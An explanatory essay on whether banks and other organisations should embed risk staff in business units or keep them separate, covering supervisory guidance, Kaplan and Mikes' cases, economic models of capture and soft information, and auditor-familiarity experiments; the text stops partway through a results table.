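# Embedding Risk Staff in Business Units or Keeping Them Separate

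## The choice between embedded and separate risk staff

Organisations that take risks employ people to check those risks, such as a bank's loans and trades or a space agency's spacecraft designs. Embedded risk staff work day to day in the team whose risks they check. A separate risk function is a department that checks risk from outside the business units and has its own management. Large banks generally have both and argue about the balance. Auditors and government inspectors have long faced a similar choice, and AI companies now face it when they decide where to put the people who judge whether a model is safe enough to release.

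Risk staff who work inside a business unit learn more about the team but find it harder to refuse its requests. Suppose a bond trader may hold up to $50 million of one company's bonds. A client wants to sell her a large block, so she asks for a temporary limit of $80 million and says she can sell the excess within a week.

A risk manager who sits on the desk hears about a trade before anyone fills in a form. He remembers that the last position expected to take a week to sell took three, and he knows that the trader has had a bad month and that the head of the desk is short of the quarter's target. This is soft information, which is hard to write down and hard for anyone else to verify. It lets him ask an awkward question early enough to change the size of the trade. But he has to keep sitting beside the same trader, and after two years of hearing why the desk's bonds are easier to sell than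 the models imply, he may have come to believe it.

His colleague in a separate department receives a form with figures on it. She can see, as he may not, that two other desks already hold the same company's bonds, so the bank is more exposed than any one trader realises. She can refuse with little social discomfort. But she has never heard about the three weeks or the bad month, and she must take the trader's account of the market more or less on trust. If she refuses on the strength of a model alone, the trader can plausibly complain to the head of the division that the risk department does not understand the business.

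Embedded and separate risk staff are both supposed to provide challenge, which means questioning a risk-taker's assumptions or decision with a real chance of changing it. Challenge requires knowledge and the freedom to object. The worry behind the debate is that moving a risk manager into or out of a business unit increases one but reduces the other.

### Where embedded staff fall among the three lines

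Banks usually describe their checking arrangements as "three lines of defence". The Basel Committee, a forum in which central banks and bank supervisors agree common standards, uses this model in its guidance. Its *Corporate governance principles for banks* (2015) covers the risk roles of all three lines, and its *Corporate governance* (2026), a draft restatement of its guidance, defines each line. The first line is the business itself, the desks and lending teams that take risks and answer for managing them. The second line is the risk management and compliance functions, which oversee the business and must be independent of it. The third line is internal audit, which checks the other two.

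Embedded staff fit this scheme awkwardly. A risk manager on the bond desk who reports to the head of the desk belongs to the first line, whatever his job title. Many banks have whole teams of such people, who test procedures, follow up breaches of limits and prepare the business's own assessment of its risks. The banks call them "1B" (the traders are "1A") or "line 1.5". The Basel definition has no intermediate line, so a team that answers only to the head of a business is in the first line, even if the name "line 1.5" suggests that it is partly independent.

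A risk manager who sits in a business unit belongs to the second line if he reports to the bank's chief risk officer, even if he has the same seat and the same conversations as one who reports to the unit's head. He may also report to both. Knowing where he sits is not enough to tell who can dismiss him, and an organisation chart doesn't show how much he knows about the desk.

The Basel text bars internal auditors from developing or operating anything in the first two lines, since they would then be auditing their own work. In banks, the choice about embedding therefore mostly concerns the second line and the control teams inside the first.

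### What "embedding" bundles together

A risk manager's closeness to a business team can mean at least seven different things. She may sit at the team's desk, and she may share its daily work by attending meetings and helping to redesign trades before anyone submits them. Closeness can also depend on whether she stays with the team for six months or six years, whether she sees plans as they form or only the finished proposal, whom she reports to, who sets her pay, and whether she can veto a decision or only advise on it.

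The choice between embedded and separate risk staff concerns where they work, what they do each day, how long they stay there and what information they can get. Reporting line, pay and veto power are separate decisions. In principle, a risk manager could sit on the trading floor while an independent department employs her, pays her and backs her refusals. In practice, organisations tend to change these things together. A bank that moves its risk managers off the trading floor after a scandal will often change their boss, bonus scheme and authority in the same reorganisation. If losses then fall, the move off the trading floor may not be the cause. The best-known attempt to sort these arrangements into types has the same problem.

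### Three arrangements: independent experts, facilitators and embedded experts

In *Managing Risks* (2012), Robert Kaplan and Anette Mikes, then both at Harvard Business School, reported on ten years of research in companies. They were interested mainly in what they call strategy risks, which a company accepts willingly to earn a return. They argue that rules can deal with rogue employees but that strategy risks need discussion, and they found three ways of staffing that discussion.

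Some organizations periodically bring in independent experts from outside a project. One is the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which manages unmanned space missions for NASA. JPL lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in September 1999 because of a navigation error that arose when engineers worked in feet and pounds instead of the metric units NASA required. That December it lost the Mars Polar Lander, probably because a software fault shut off the descent rocket 40 metres above the surface. According to Kaplan and Mikes (2016), in *Risk Management*, reviews of JPL's failures in that decade found that its risk assurance staff had concentrated on quality-control checklists, while errors such as the mismatched units went unnoticed inside separate engineering departments.

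JPL then hired a veteran aerospace engineer, Gentry Lee, to build a new approach. A risk review board of technical experts from outside the project questioned the engineers' designs and their estimates of what could fail. The full board met only once or twice a year, but its head met the project leader quarterly. The board also had authority over money. A simple extension of an earlier mission had to carry a financial reserve of 10% to 20%, and a component that had never worked even on Earth could require 50% to 75%. JPL deferred or cancelled projects that could not fund their reserves.

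Facilitators run the discussion and leave the judgements to others. At Hydro One, a Canadian electricity company, the chief risk officer John Fraser held dozens of workshops a year for employees of all ranks. Participants voted anonymously, on a scale of 1 to 5, on each risk's likelihood and impact and on the strength of the existing controls. They discussed the results, agreed on a map of the main risks and named an owner for each. The company directed capital towards projects that reduced risk, so a manager who hid a problem also lost a chance at funding. Fraser's group did not need deep technical knowledge to do this, though it brought in specialists to question line engineers' investment plans.

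Embedded experts work beside the people who take the risks. JP Morgan Private Bank adopted this model in 2007. Its risk managers sat within the business and reported both to its executives and to a central, independent risk function. They asked portfolio managers how a proposed trade would affect the whole portfolio, in ordinary conditions and in a crisis. One of them, Gregoriy Zhikarev, described portfolio managers who brought him three trades that all added to the same type of risk. He said that nine times out of ten the manager had not intended this, and the two of them redesigned the trades together. Zhikarev was describing his own usefulness, so the ratio should be treated with some caution. Still, his account shows that working closely can let risk managers and portfolio managers correct trades before they are made, without a veto.

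Kaplan and Mikes explain the differences largely by how fast the risks change. The physics of a Mars landing stays the same for the life of a project, so reviewing the risks once a year can be enough. A bank's exposure can shift with a single trade, so an annual review would come too late. This is a good reason for frequent contact between risk staff and traders, but a weaker reason to place risk staff on the trading desk permanently, since a separate department can also check positions every day.

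The cases cannot settle how much it matters where risk staff sit, because JPL's board and the Private Bank's risk managers differed in power as well as in location and how often they met the risk-takers. JPL's board controlled reserves, while Kaplan and Mikes, in their 2016 paper, describe the Private Bank's risk chief as an expert and devil's advocate who did not make the decisions. That paper also changes JPL's label from the "independent experts" of 2012 to "business partner", because the risk function there influenced which missions went ahead. JPL's reviewers were independent in where they worked but deeply involved in the laboratory's decisions, so neither label fully describes them.

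The sample for the 2016 paper was also limited to organisations whose risk systems had lasted at least five years and had the active support of top management. It would not include embedded risk managers who lost their independence and whose posts were quietly abolished. The cases show that all three arrangements can work under a sympathetic chief executive, but not how often each one fails.

### Going native, and the opposite failure

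Kaplan and Mikes write that the chief danger of the embedded model is that risk managers "go native", aligning themselves with the inner circle of the unit's leadership and becoming "deal makers rather than deal questioners". Their article appeared in June 2012, a month after JPMorgan disclosed a large trading loss in a different part of the group.

The phrase originally described travellers and anthropologists who adopted the ways of the people they lived among. Applied to risk staff, it means coming to share the aims and assumptions of the team they are meant to check. Auditors use the term "familiarity threat" for a similar danger, that long or close contact with a client will make a reviewer too accepting of the client's work.

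Going native is different from being afraid. A risk manager who is afraid thinks a trade is reckless but keeps quiet because the head of the desk sets her bonus. Having someone else set her pay might be enough to get her to speak up. A risk manager who has gone native sincerely thinks the trade is fine and would approve it whoever set her pay. Moving her to another team, or bringing in a second reviewer who has never met the traders, is a more promising remedy. The warning in the 2012 article doesn't distinguish between the two problems, since a person can align with an inner circle out of conviction or ambition.

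An embedded risk manager who raises fewer objections in her third year than in her first may have absorbed the desk's optimism, or she may have learned that half of her early objections were mistaken. Counting her objections won't show which happened. To find out, someone has to check how the trades she let through turned out.

Kaplan and Mikes make the senior risk officer, and ultimately the chief executive, responsible for preventing it, but they do not say how. The one structural safeguard in their example is the second reporting line, which means an embedded risk manager also answers to somebody outside the business unit.

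Separation can fail just as badly. The 2016 paper quotes a chief risk officer at a retail bank, given the pseudonym Saxon Bank, who found on arrival a risk function "so independent as to be totally irrelevant". Its staff wrote criticisms of the business after the event. The financial firms in that study responded by keeping both a central function to oversee risk and compliance and a separate group of experienced risk managers inside the business to advise on exposures as they changed. This is a sensible arrangement because overseeing the business can conflict with advising it. However, it requires two sets of risk staff and leaves open which group prevails when they disagree about the bond trader's request.

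### What bank supervisors ask for

Supervisors have not chosen between the two models. They want risk staff to be independent of business units but in contact with them, and most of their detailed guidance is about independence. The Basel Committee's 2015 principles remain current. In February 2026 the Basel Committee (2026) consulted on a shorter, reorganised version of all its guidance and did not intend to add new expectations. Its documents have no legal force, and national authorities decide how to apply them.

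In its restated text, the Basel Committee accepts that risk managers commonly "work closely with individual business units", but the risk function as a whole must be "sufficiently independent" of those units and take no part in generating revenue. It must have access to every business line that could create a material risk. Its staff need market and product knowledge, and they should be able and willing to challenge the business. The chief risk officer reports to the board or its risk committee, which approves any decision to remove the officer. The bank should disclose a removal publicly. Business lines may not set the pay of the control staff who oversee them.

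Most of these safeguards concern reporting line, pay and authority. The principle on the risk function contains no rule about where risk managers sit or how long they may stay with one unit. A footnote cautiously supports rotating staff between business and risk roles, which some banks encourage or require. Rotation helps each side understand the other, but a risk manager should not oversee activities for which she previously had line responsibility. Another footnote discusses chief risk officers who sit on the committee that approves loans. They learn early about new exposures, but may later have to criticise a loan they helped to approve. Some banks prefer to let them veto a loan but not vote for it.

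In 2014 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, set out "heightened standards" for large banks. Mondaq's *OCC Proposes To Raise Threshold For Applying Guidelines Establishing Heightened Standards* explains that a covered bank needs a written framework for governing risk across a version of the three lines: front line units, independent risk management and internal audit. The standards apply to banks with at least $50 billion in assets, and to some smaller banks that belong to a covered group or run especially complex operations.

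In December 2025, the OCC proposed raising the threshold for its heightened standards from $50 billion to $700 billion (OCC, 2025). Mondaq's *OCC Proposes Higher Threshold For Applying Heightened Standards* reports that this would cut the number of covered organisations from 31 to five. Jarvis (2025) reports a cut from 38 lenders to eight. The counts may differ because some groups own more than one bank. The OCC also asked whether to redefine "front line unit" and "independent risk management", and whether to give banks more freedom to decide which unit does which job. Looser definitions could give banks more room in classifying their 1B teams. OCC (2026) included no final version of the proposal among the rules it listed between April and 1 September, so the $50 billion threshold still seems to apply.

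## What formal models say about closeness and independence

Economists have modelled both of the bond desk's problems since the 1980s, usually separately. In models of capture, the reviewer knows about a danger but keeps quiet for personal gain. In models of lost information, the person with the power to refuse knows too little to use it, or the person who could find out has no incentive to. The models are too simple to forecast how often a bank will fail, but they show the conditions under which closeness helps or hurts.

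### Capture: why a reviewer might hide what he knows

The standard account of capture comes from Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, a 1985 working paper published in a journal in 1986. A principal owns the organisation, an agent does the work, and a supervisor watches the agent on the principal's behalf. The agent knows something that affects what the principal should pay him, such as how easy his job is. The supervisor sometimes finds proof of it. He can't forge proof, but he can hide it and report that he found nothing.

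Suppose the proof would cost the agent $100,000. The agent will pay up to that amount to suppress it, and the supervisor will accept any offer larger than his reward for handing it over. To prevent the deal, the principal must offer a reward of at least $100,000 for damaging evidence, or change the agent's contract so that he has less to hide. Both remedies cost her something, so a supervisor who might be bribed is worth less to her than one who can't be. Tirole argues that such coalitions can considerably reduce both the effort put into supervision and the information passed up the hierarchy.

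The agent may also pay the supervisor to stop looking. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, add this possibility to Tirole's model. An auditor would have more trouble detecting this kind of collusion because there would be no hidden evidence to find. They find that the principal can ignore it when supervision is likely to produce information with little effort.

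In *The Life Cycle of Regulatory Agencies*, Martimort (1999) models capture as the result of repeated dealings between an interest group and the agency that regulates it. No court will enforce their secret deals, but each side can do a favour today because it expects one back later. How far capture goes depends on how patient the parties are and what they know. Martimort also links how hard it is to make side deals to the design of the institution.

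By this logic, capture grows with the length of the relationship, but much of the effect comes from the time remaining. A risk manager who leaves the desk next month gains little from doing the traders a favour that they would repay in a year, while one who expects to stay for five years gains much more. Time already served also matters if it has taught the two sides that they can trust each other. A known departure date should therefore weaken a side deal, and banks' rotation of loan officers helps to test this prediction.

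A departure date offers less protection if the desk can hire the reviewer afterwards. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, show that a firm may prefer promising a regulator a lucrative job to paying a bribe because hiring is public, so other regulators can see that the firm rewards leniency. In their model, allowing or refusing such moves according to what the regulator reported is usually more efficient than banning them. For a bank, rotating a risk manager to another risk post and rotating him into a trading job may therefore have opposite effects on his independence.

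### Lost information: why a distant reviewer may know too little

The case for closeness rests largely on soft information. *Information Production and Capital Allocation* (Stein, 2002) models how such information affects the way firms allocate capital. An earlier version of the model (Stein, 2000) gives the example of a loan officer in Little Rock, Arkansas, who comes to believe that the president of a small company is honest, prudent and hardworking, but can't prove it in a report. If he runs his own small bank, he can lend based on that belief. If he works for a large bank, head office may decide that prospects look better in Tulsa and cut the funds for Little Rock. His research would then be wasted, and because he can foresee this, he does less of it.

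Stein's model has two divisions with two projects each. Every project is equally likely to be good or bad, and the firm has four units of capital. A division manager with two units who knows which of his projects is good can put both units into it. With the returns in Stein's example, this knowledge adds 0.02 to the division's expected output. If head office can always recognise a division with two good projects and gives it all the capital, a manager with one good project has nothing to invest a quarter of the time, because that is how often the other division has two good projects. The value of his knowledge then falls to 0.015.

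The result reverses if the manager can prove what he has learned. He can use the proof to get a larger budget, and with the same returns, his private gain from research can be more than ten times what it is without proof. But he shows head office only good news. When he is silent, his superiors can't tell whether he found something bad or nothing at all. If managers can turn soft information into hard information by documenting it, they also spend too much time writing reports.

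Stein studied investment, but his argument applies fairly well to risk staff. A separate department that decides from forms will receive thorough forms that leave out awkward facts where possible. It may never learn that a bond sale took three weeks, even if the embedded risk manager remembers it. If he expects the department to use its figures to override his judgement every time, he has little reason to keep learning about the desk.

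A veto doesn't solve this problem by itself. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, separate formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over decisions. In their model a boss and a subordinate each try to find out which of several projects is worth doing. The boss succeeds with probability E and the subordinate with probability e. If she succeeds, she picks the project she likes best. If only he succeeds, she approves whatever he proposes, because choosing blindly could be disastrous and his proposal is likely to be tolerable. He therefore controls the decision with probability (1 − E) × e. With E at 0.2 and e at 0.8, he controls it 64% of the time and she controls it 20% of the time, although she could overrule him on every occasion. (In the remaining 16% neither knows enough and nothing happens.)

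Aghion and Tirole show that when a boss is overloaded or a decision is urgent, real authority moves down the hierarchy. A risk department that covers twenty desks and has an hour to answer each request is in much the same position as that boss. The department could investigate more, but a subordinate who expects to be overruled puts less effort into finding things out. Scrutiny has this drawback when nobody yet knows what the right decision is. When everyone knows in advance what counts as wrong, as with embezzlement, closer checking improves behaviour.

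Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, finds that the bank should let a knowledgeable but biased person decide, provided the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the bank's own uncertainty, because information gets distorted when that person only advises. Suppose, with invented figures, that the right limit for the bond trader is equally likely to lie anywhere between $40 million and $90 million. Only the embedded risk manager knows the right limit, and he leans towards the desk, so he always wants a limit $5 million higher than the bank would. If he decides, the limit is always $5 million too high. If he only advises, he has a reason to exaggerate and the bank has a reason to discount what he says. He can credibly tell the bank only whether the right limit is above or below $55 million. The bank then sets a limit of $72.5 million or $47.5 million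 and misses the right limit by about $7 million on average.

Dessein also finds that keeping a veto usually leaves the principal worse off unless the conflict is extreme. This is awkward for bank supervisors, who want risk functions to challenge the business. But the type of decision matters. The bank in this example was choosing an amount, whereas *Accept or Reject* (Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2014) studies yes-or-no decisions. It finds that when the principal has no information of her own and the adviser's bias is small, taking his advice and letting him decide lead to the same outcome. A bank may therefore lose little by keeping the final say on yes-or-no decisions, but rather more if it also keeps the power to set every limit.

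Dessein, like Aghion and Tirole, identifies cases for handing the decision to an intermediary. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the intermediary's aims lie between the boss's and the subordinate's, which reassures subordinates that their efforts won't be wasted. A risk manager with some sympathy for the desk may therefore be a better choice than one with none, but it is difficult to keep his aims between the desk's and the boss's.

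### When independence fails on the trading floor

Landier, Sraer and Thesmar (2009), in *Financial Risk Management*, apply this kind of reasoning to traders and risk managers. In their model, a trader chooses between two assets with the same expected value, one riskier than the other. Each pays off in a different state of the world. The two states are equally likely, and everyone sees evidence about which one is coming. The trader shares in gains but not in losses, so she leans towards the riskier asset even when the evidence points to the safer one.

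The risk manager then approves or refuses the trade. He also receives a reward if it succeeds and loses nothing if it fails, but approving it uses capital he could have allocated elsewhere. He learns this cost after the trader has chosen an asset, and approves only if his expected reward exceeds it. He is therefore less likely to approve an asset when the evidence is against it.

When the evidence favours the safer asset, the trader follows it if

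p × A(safe) × g(safe) > (1 − p) × A(risky) × g(risky)

Here p is the probability that the evidence is right, A is the probability that the risk manager approves the asset, and g is what the trader gets if the asset pays off. The trader proposes the better asset because she expects the risk manager to be more likely to approve it. Much of his influence therefore comes before he refuses anything, and a count of refusals would understate it.

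The condition is harder to meet when the trader's rewards rise more steeply with large gains, when the riskier asset becomes even riskier, or when the risk manager shares more of the upside. To illustrate how much the risk manager's pay can matter, the table uses invented numbers to show the point at which the trader stops following the evidence. It assumes that the evidence is right 70% of the time and that the chance of approval rises in proportion to the reward the risk manager expects.

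| Arrangement | The trader follows the evidence if the riskier asset would pay her less than |
|---|---|
| Every trade goes through | 2.3 times what the safer one would |
| Risk manager's reward rises with gains exactly as hers does | 2.3 times |
| Risk manager gets the same reward for any successful trade | 5.4 times |
| Same flat reward, but she can promise him something for approving | 3.7 times |

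A risk manager with the trader's incentives adds nothing in this example. One with a flat reward more than doubles the temptation that the bank can withstand, but side payments undo about half of that gain. The last row assumes that the risk manager's flat reward equals what the trader would earn on the safer asset. Landier and colleagues have in mind favours such as a future job in the front office, where the traders work. They also find that side payments do more damage as the gap between the trader's upside and the risk manager's widens. Flat pay widens that gap, so it makes the risk manager impartial but also easier to sway with side payments.

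The bank can also charge more for capital when a trade goes against the evidence, and in the model a high enough charge always works. In practice, if the evidence is poor or the bank bases the charge on market prices during a boom, the charge may be too small to change anyone's mind.

The paper quotes the head of risk at KfW, a German bank, who praised central risk management because its staff are "not involved at the personal level". But the baseline model leaves out both personal involvement and location. The trader and risk manager see the same evidence, and independence depends on pay. A risk manager with flat pay would be just as independent on the trading floor as elsewhere. The model is therefore good support for separate pay, but it gives no reason to change where risk managers sit.

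### A worked example of the trade-off

None of these models combines the benefit and the drawback of closeness in one calculation. The following illustration does, with invented numbers. Let c measure how close a reviewer is to the team, from 0 for fully separate to 1 for fully embedded. She notices a problem with probability 0.3 + 0.6c. If she notices it, she acts on it with probability 1 − 0.7c. Her chance of catching the problem is the product of these two probabilities.

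| Closeness (c) | Notices | Acts, having noticed | Catches the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.83 | 0.37 |
| 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.39 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

In the model, a fully embedded reviewer notices three times as many problems as a separate one but catches fewer. The reviewer who catches the most is a little under halfway between separate and fully embedded, and misses about six problems in ten.

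The best position depends on how much embedding raises the chance of noticing a problem and how much it lowers the chance of acting on it. If full embedding reduced the chance of acting by 0.3 instead of 0.7, full embedding would be best and would catch 63% of problems. If it raised the chance of noticing by only 0.2 instead of 0.6, full separation would be best. People who disagree about embedding may be assuming different sizes for these effects, perhaps because they have worked in different places. For example, a desk that trades unusual bonds has more soft information to offer than one that trades government debt.

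The example also treats closeness as a single quantity. If independent pay made the reviewer more willing to act while she stayed on the desk, it would flatten the slope of 0.7 without reducing what she knows.

### Separating the finder from the judge

If closeness makes risk staff better at noticing problems but worse at acting on them, an organisation could give the two jobs to different people. An embedded finder notices a problem with probability 0.9, as in the last row of the table, and passes the facts on with probability h (for honesty). A separate judge, who has no ties to the desk, acts on what she hears with probability j. Together they catch a problem with probability 0.9 × h × j.

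Splitting the work between a finder and a judge beats the best single reviewer only if h × j is above about 0.43. If the finder reports 80% of what he notices (h = 0.8) and the judge acts on 70% of those reports (j = 0.7), h × j is 0.56 and the pair catch half of all problems. But suppose closeness affects the finder's reports as much as it affected the embedded reviewer's actions, so that h is also 0.3. The pair then catch only 27% of problems even if the judge acts on every report, because the main loss now occurs when the finder reports problems instead of when someone decides whether to act on them.

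Using a finder and a judge also takes two salaries, so comparing the pair with one reviewer is generous to the pair. Two reviewers at the best distance, working independently of each other, would together catch about 63% of problems. To match them, the finder and the judge would need h × j of about 0.7. The required value is probably lower in practice, because real reviewers would tend to miss the same problems. The calculation also leaves out any problems the judge might find herself.

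Capture mainly threatens h, because the finder is the one with something to hide and someone to please. Soft information mainly threatens j, because the judge can't verify a hunch and may not feel able to stop a trade based on one. Giving her more power is the obvious remedy, but it can make the finder less candid. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate withholds early information from a boss with formal authority when their aims differ enough, because a better-informed boss is more likely to overrule him. Similarly, a finder may stop mentioning trades if he expects the judge to block any trade he mentions.

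It might help to choose a judge who leans the opposite way from the finder, or to put such a person between the finder and the final decision-maker. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* examines a minister who hears from a junior official through a senior one with the opposite bias. The senior official can make it easier for the junior to be truthful by filtering what the junior says. For some degrees of disagreement, the minister then does better to keep the decision than to delegate it, contrary to Dessein's result for direct advice. The bank's equivalent would be a sceptical head of risk between the embedded staff and the committee that sets limits.

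### What the models leave out

The people in these models know their own interests and pursue them. A supervisor in Tirole's model who hides a problem knows it is a problem. A risk manager who has adopted the business unit's views doesn't see the problem, so a bigger reward for damaging evidence wouldn't change what he reports. Experiments on unconscious bias are a better guide to his behavior than models of side payments.

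The model can represent a risk manager who has already become optimistic. Landier and colleagues note that greater optimism in the trader would have the same effect as steeper pay, and the same could be said of optimism in the risk manager. But the model does not explain why working beside the trader for two years would make the risk manager optimistic.

Some later work comes closer to describing capture without a bargain. *Soft regulatory capture* (Pflüger, 2020) builds on a model by Per Agrell and Axel Gautier in which capture is self-enforcing. The regulated firm supplies research that favours its own case, and the regulator uses it because gathering independent information is expensive. Neither side has to promise anything. A risk manager who relies on the desk's own estimate of how quickly it can sell a bond is doing something similar, and working in a separate building would not prevent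 it.

The worked example also assumes that a closer reviewer always notices more. Landier and colleagues cite a model by Yeon-Koo Che and Navin Kartik in which an adviser who starts from different beliefs has more reason to search for evidence, because he expects it to change the decision-maker's mind. A risk manager who has come to agree with the desk loses that motive. He may look less hard at what the traders do even as he gets to know them better. If so, the best place for a single reviewer is further from the desk than the example suggests.

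## Laboratory experiments on familiarity and judgement

Experiments can test whether a reviewer on close terms with a team sincerely sees less wrong with its work, a possibility the formal models leave out. Most of these experiments study auditors, the outside accountants who check a company's books, because the company they check also pays them.

### The familiarity threat and two ways it could work

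In 2000 the US Independence Standards Board listed familiarity with the client as one of five threats to auditors' independence. But Bamber and Iyer (2007) point out in *Auditors' Identification with Their Clients and Its Effect on Auditors' Objectivity* that auditors also need familiarity to understand the client.

One explanation for the threat is client identification, the feeling that you belong with the client or share its values. A risk manager who identifies with the bond desk thinks of its profits as partly his own. Another is that people read ambiguous evidence in a self-serving way. If the facts could support a limit of either $60 million or $80 million, he settles on the figure that suits the people he works for and believes it is right. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, use the term "moral seduction" in explaining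 why professionals often don't notice how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

The best remedy depends on this distinction. A stronger tie to some other group might counteract identification. Tighter rules, or asking someone with no stake in the answer, may help more if the problem is how people interpret doubtful evidence.

### Measuring identification with a client

Researchers usually measure identification with a questionnaire, using questions such as whether someone says "we" when talking about an organisation or takes criticism of it personally. Bamber and Iyer surveyed practising auditors and found that those who identified more with a client were more inclined to accept its preferred accounting. Svanberg and Öhman (2015), in *Auditors' identification with their clients*, found the same pattern among 141 auditors at smaller Swedish firms, and also linked identification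 to other acts that lower audit quality.

Liking a client and feeling part of it may have different effects. Herda and Lavelle (2015) report in *Client identification and client commitment in a privately held client setting* that identification with a client and commitment to it have opposite effects on objectivity. A risk manager could plausibly refuse a trade because they care about the desk's future.

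These surveys cover real working relationships, some of them presumably long, but they can't show that identification causes leniency. An auditor who has given way to a client may come to identify with it afterwards, partly to justify what he did. Experiments avoid this problem because the researcher assigns the clients.

### Paying people to be accurate

*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports the most direct test of self-serving judgement. In the first experiment, 139 auditors at one of the Big Four accounting firms each read five cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half read that the company had hired them as its auditor, and half that they were working for an outside investor. Those assigned to the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those assigned to the investor. The difference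 was less than half a case in five, or a little over a third of a standard deviation. Years of experience made no difference.

The effect is small, but the manipulation was only a line or two of text about an imaginary client. The auditors also had reason to be careful. They had recently moved from Arthur Andersen, which shut down after its conviction for obstructing justice, and they had signed a consent form titled "Auditor independence and bias". No auditors judged the cases without a client, so the investor's auditors may have become stricter, rather than the company's auditors becoming more lenient.

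The second experiment put 112 people, mostly young adults recruited around two universities, into groups of four, made up of a buyer and a seller of a company and an agent for each. The agents first advised their own side on the price. They then wrote a valuation that only the experimenter would see, and earned an extra $3 if it came within $3 million of a neutral valuation by a panel of professors, which was $14 million. Sellers' agents still valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' agents at $9.8 million.

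The agents knew their role had influenced them but underestimated how much. Sellers' agents thought it had raised their figure by about $0.9 million, and buyers' agents thought it had lowered theirs by about $0.1 million. Together, these estimates account for about $1 million of a gap of nearly $8 million.

The researchers also varied the agents' pay. Some received a fixed fee, some shared in their client's gains, and some could win future business from the client. The type of pay had no significant effect on the private valuations, so even agents on a fixed fee, who had nothing to gain, took their client's side. This differs from the models in the previous section, where reviewers stay independent largely because their pay is separate.

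Pay did affect the public advice. Only 17% of agents who hoped for future business endorsed their client's valuation outright, compared with about half of the others. Two-thirds of the suggestions from these agents urged the client to take a more extreme position in its own favour, so their low endorsement rate is not a sign of tougher reviewing. Each pay group had fewer than twenty agents, so the exact shares mean little, but the result is another reason not to judge a reviewer by the number of her objections.

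A third experiment, again with 112 people, tested the effect of personal contact. Some agents never met their clients, some sat beside them and exchanged only paperwork, and some chatted with them for a few minutes about home towns and hobbies. All received the same fixed fee. The private valuations again differed by side, at $16.5 million and $11.3 million, but getting acquainted made no significant difference. Agents who never met their clients were somewhat less biased than the rest, but this could easily be chance.

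Moore and colleagues therefore have good evidence that acting for someone changes what people believe, but almost no evidence that friendliness does. The agents had to argue for one side before they judged the price. Embedded risk staff are in a similar position when they help traders redesign a trade and then decide whether it is acceptable, even if they dislike the traders.

Having a reviewer write down her own figure before she sees the desk's may not be an effective precaution. In the first experiment, half of the auditors worked out the right accounting before they saw the company's version, and this had no significant effect on their approvals.

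### Changing the partner

If familiarity causes the bias, regularly replacing the reviewer should reduce it. Dopuch, King and Schwartz (2001), in *An Experimental Investigation of Retention and Rotation Requirements*, compared four sets of rules in a game between managers and auditors. One set required managers to change auditors, another required them to keep an auditor, a third required both at different points, and the last required neither. Auditors were less willing to issue reports biased towards management under the two sets that required a change of auditor.

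Without compulsory rotation, many managers chose to keep the same auditor for several periods. Those auditors reported more favourably, but the managers also invested more, so a rotation rule could remove a benefit of long relationships along with a drawback. The experiment also can't separate the effects of familiarity and self-interest, because an auditor who hopes to keep a client has a reason to please it even if he hasn't come to share its view.

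A later experiment casts some doubt on the case for rotation. According to Thomson Reuters, 226 college students played for 90 minutes. Accounting Today's *Study questions impact of audit firm rotation on auditor skepticism* reports that participants communicated anonymously in pairs by computer for 20 rounds, either changing partners after every round or keeping the same one. Managers chose aggressive or conservative reporting and could make claims about their choice. Auditors then decided whether to pay for a more thorough check.

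In *Surprising Effects of Mandatory Auditor Rotation on Audit Quality*, Bowlin, Hobson and Piercey report that the effect of rotation depended on the question auditors had in mind. When auditors assessed how likely a claim was to be true, those in long relationships became too trusting, and rotation helped. When they assessed how likely it was to be false, the rotating auditors trusted too much and those in long relationships were more sceptical. The researchers' explanation is that experience with a partner makes it easier to find support for whichever possibility one is considering.

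On the bond desk, this would mean asking the risk manager how the trader's one-week estimate could be wrong, instead of whether it seems reasonable. This would take almost no effort and use what he knows. However, changing partners every round is much more extreme than changing reviewers every few years, and the students who stayed together never learned who their partners were.

The previous section argued that a known departure date makes secret favours less attractive. It can also weaken a reviewer's effort, because someone about to leave has less to gain from learning about the team. In *Partner Rotation and PCAOB Inspections*, Winn reports an experiment in which experienced auditors put in less effort in the year before a compulsory change of partner, the senior auditor in charge of the client. A high risk of inspection by the US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight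 Board (PCAOB), partly offset this.

### A group of fellow auditors as a counterweight

In 1997 Max Bazerman and two colleagues argued that existing arrangements made it "psychologically impossible" for auditors to stay objective. *An experimental investigation of self-serving biases in an auditing trust game* (King, 2000, working paper; published version 2002) tested whether loyalty to other auditors could counteract the client's influence.

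Business students played the game in 44 pairs. The manager held money belonging to an investor and took 48%, 70% or 88% of it. The auditor guessed the percentage, and a higher guess led to a more thorough and more expensive audit. If the auditor guessed low, the auditor could expect to earn about 22 points when the manager took the least, but to lose about 4 when the manager took the most. Taking the most instead of the least then raised the manager's expected earnings from 47 to 66. The instructions avoided words such as "fraud" and "auditor".

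King had half of the pairs first play five "Get Acquainted" rounds at a flat fee, after which the auditor saw how the manager had behaved. The managers in these pairs could also send a message each round promising to take the least. Separately, half of the auditors formed a group. They introduced themselves, wore name tags, chose a team name and worked together on a quiz. They also knew that the name of the member with the highest damages would be posted on a board.

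| What the auditors experienced | Auditor trusted the manager | Manager took the least | Manager took the most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither treatment | 42% | 24% | 46% |
| Getting acquainted and promises | 68% | 24% | 62% |
| Group of fellow auditors | 31% | 41% | 34% |
| Both treatments | 48% | 25% | 51% |

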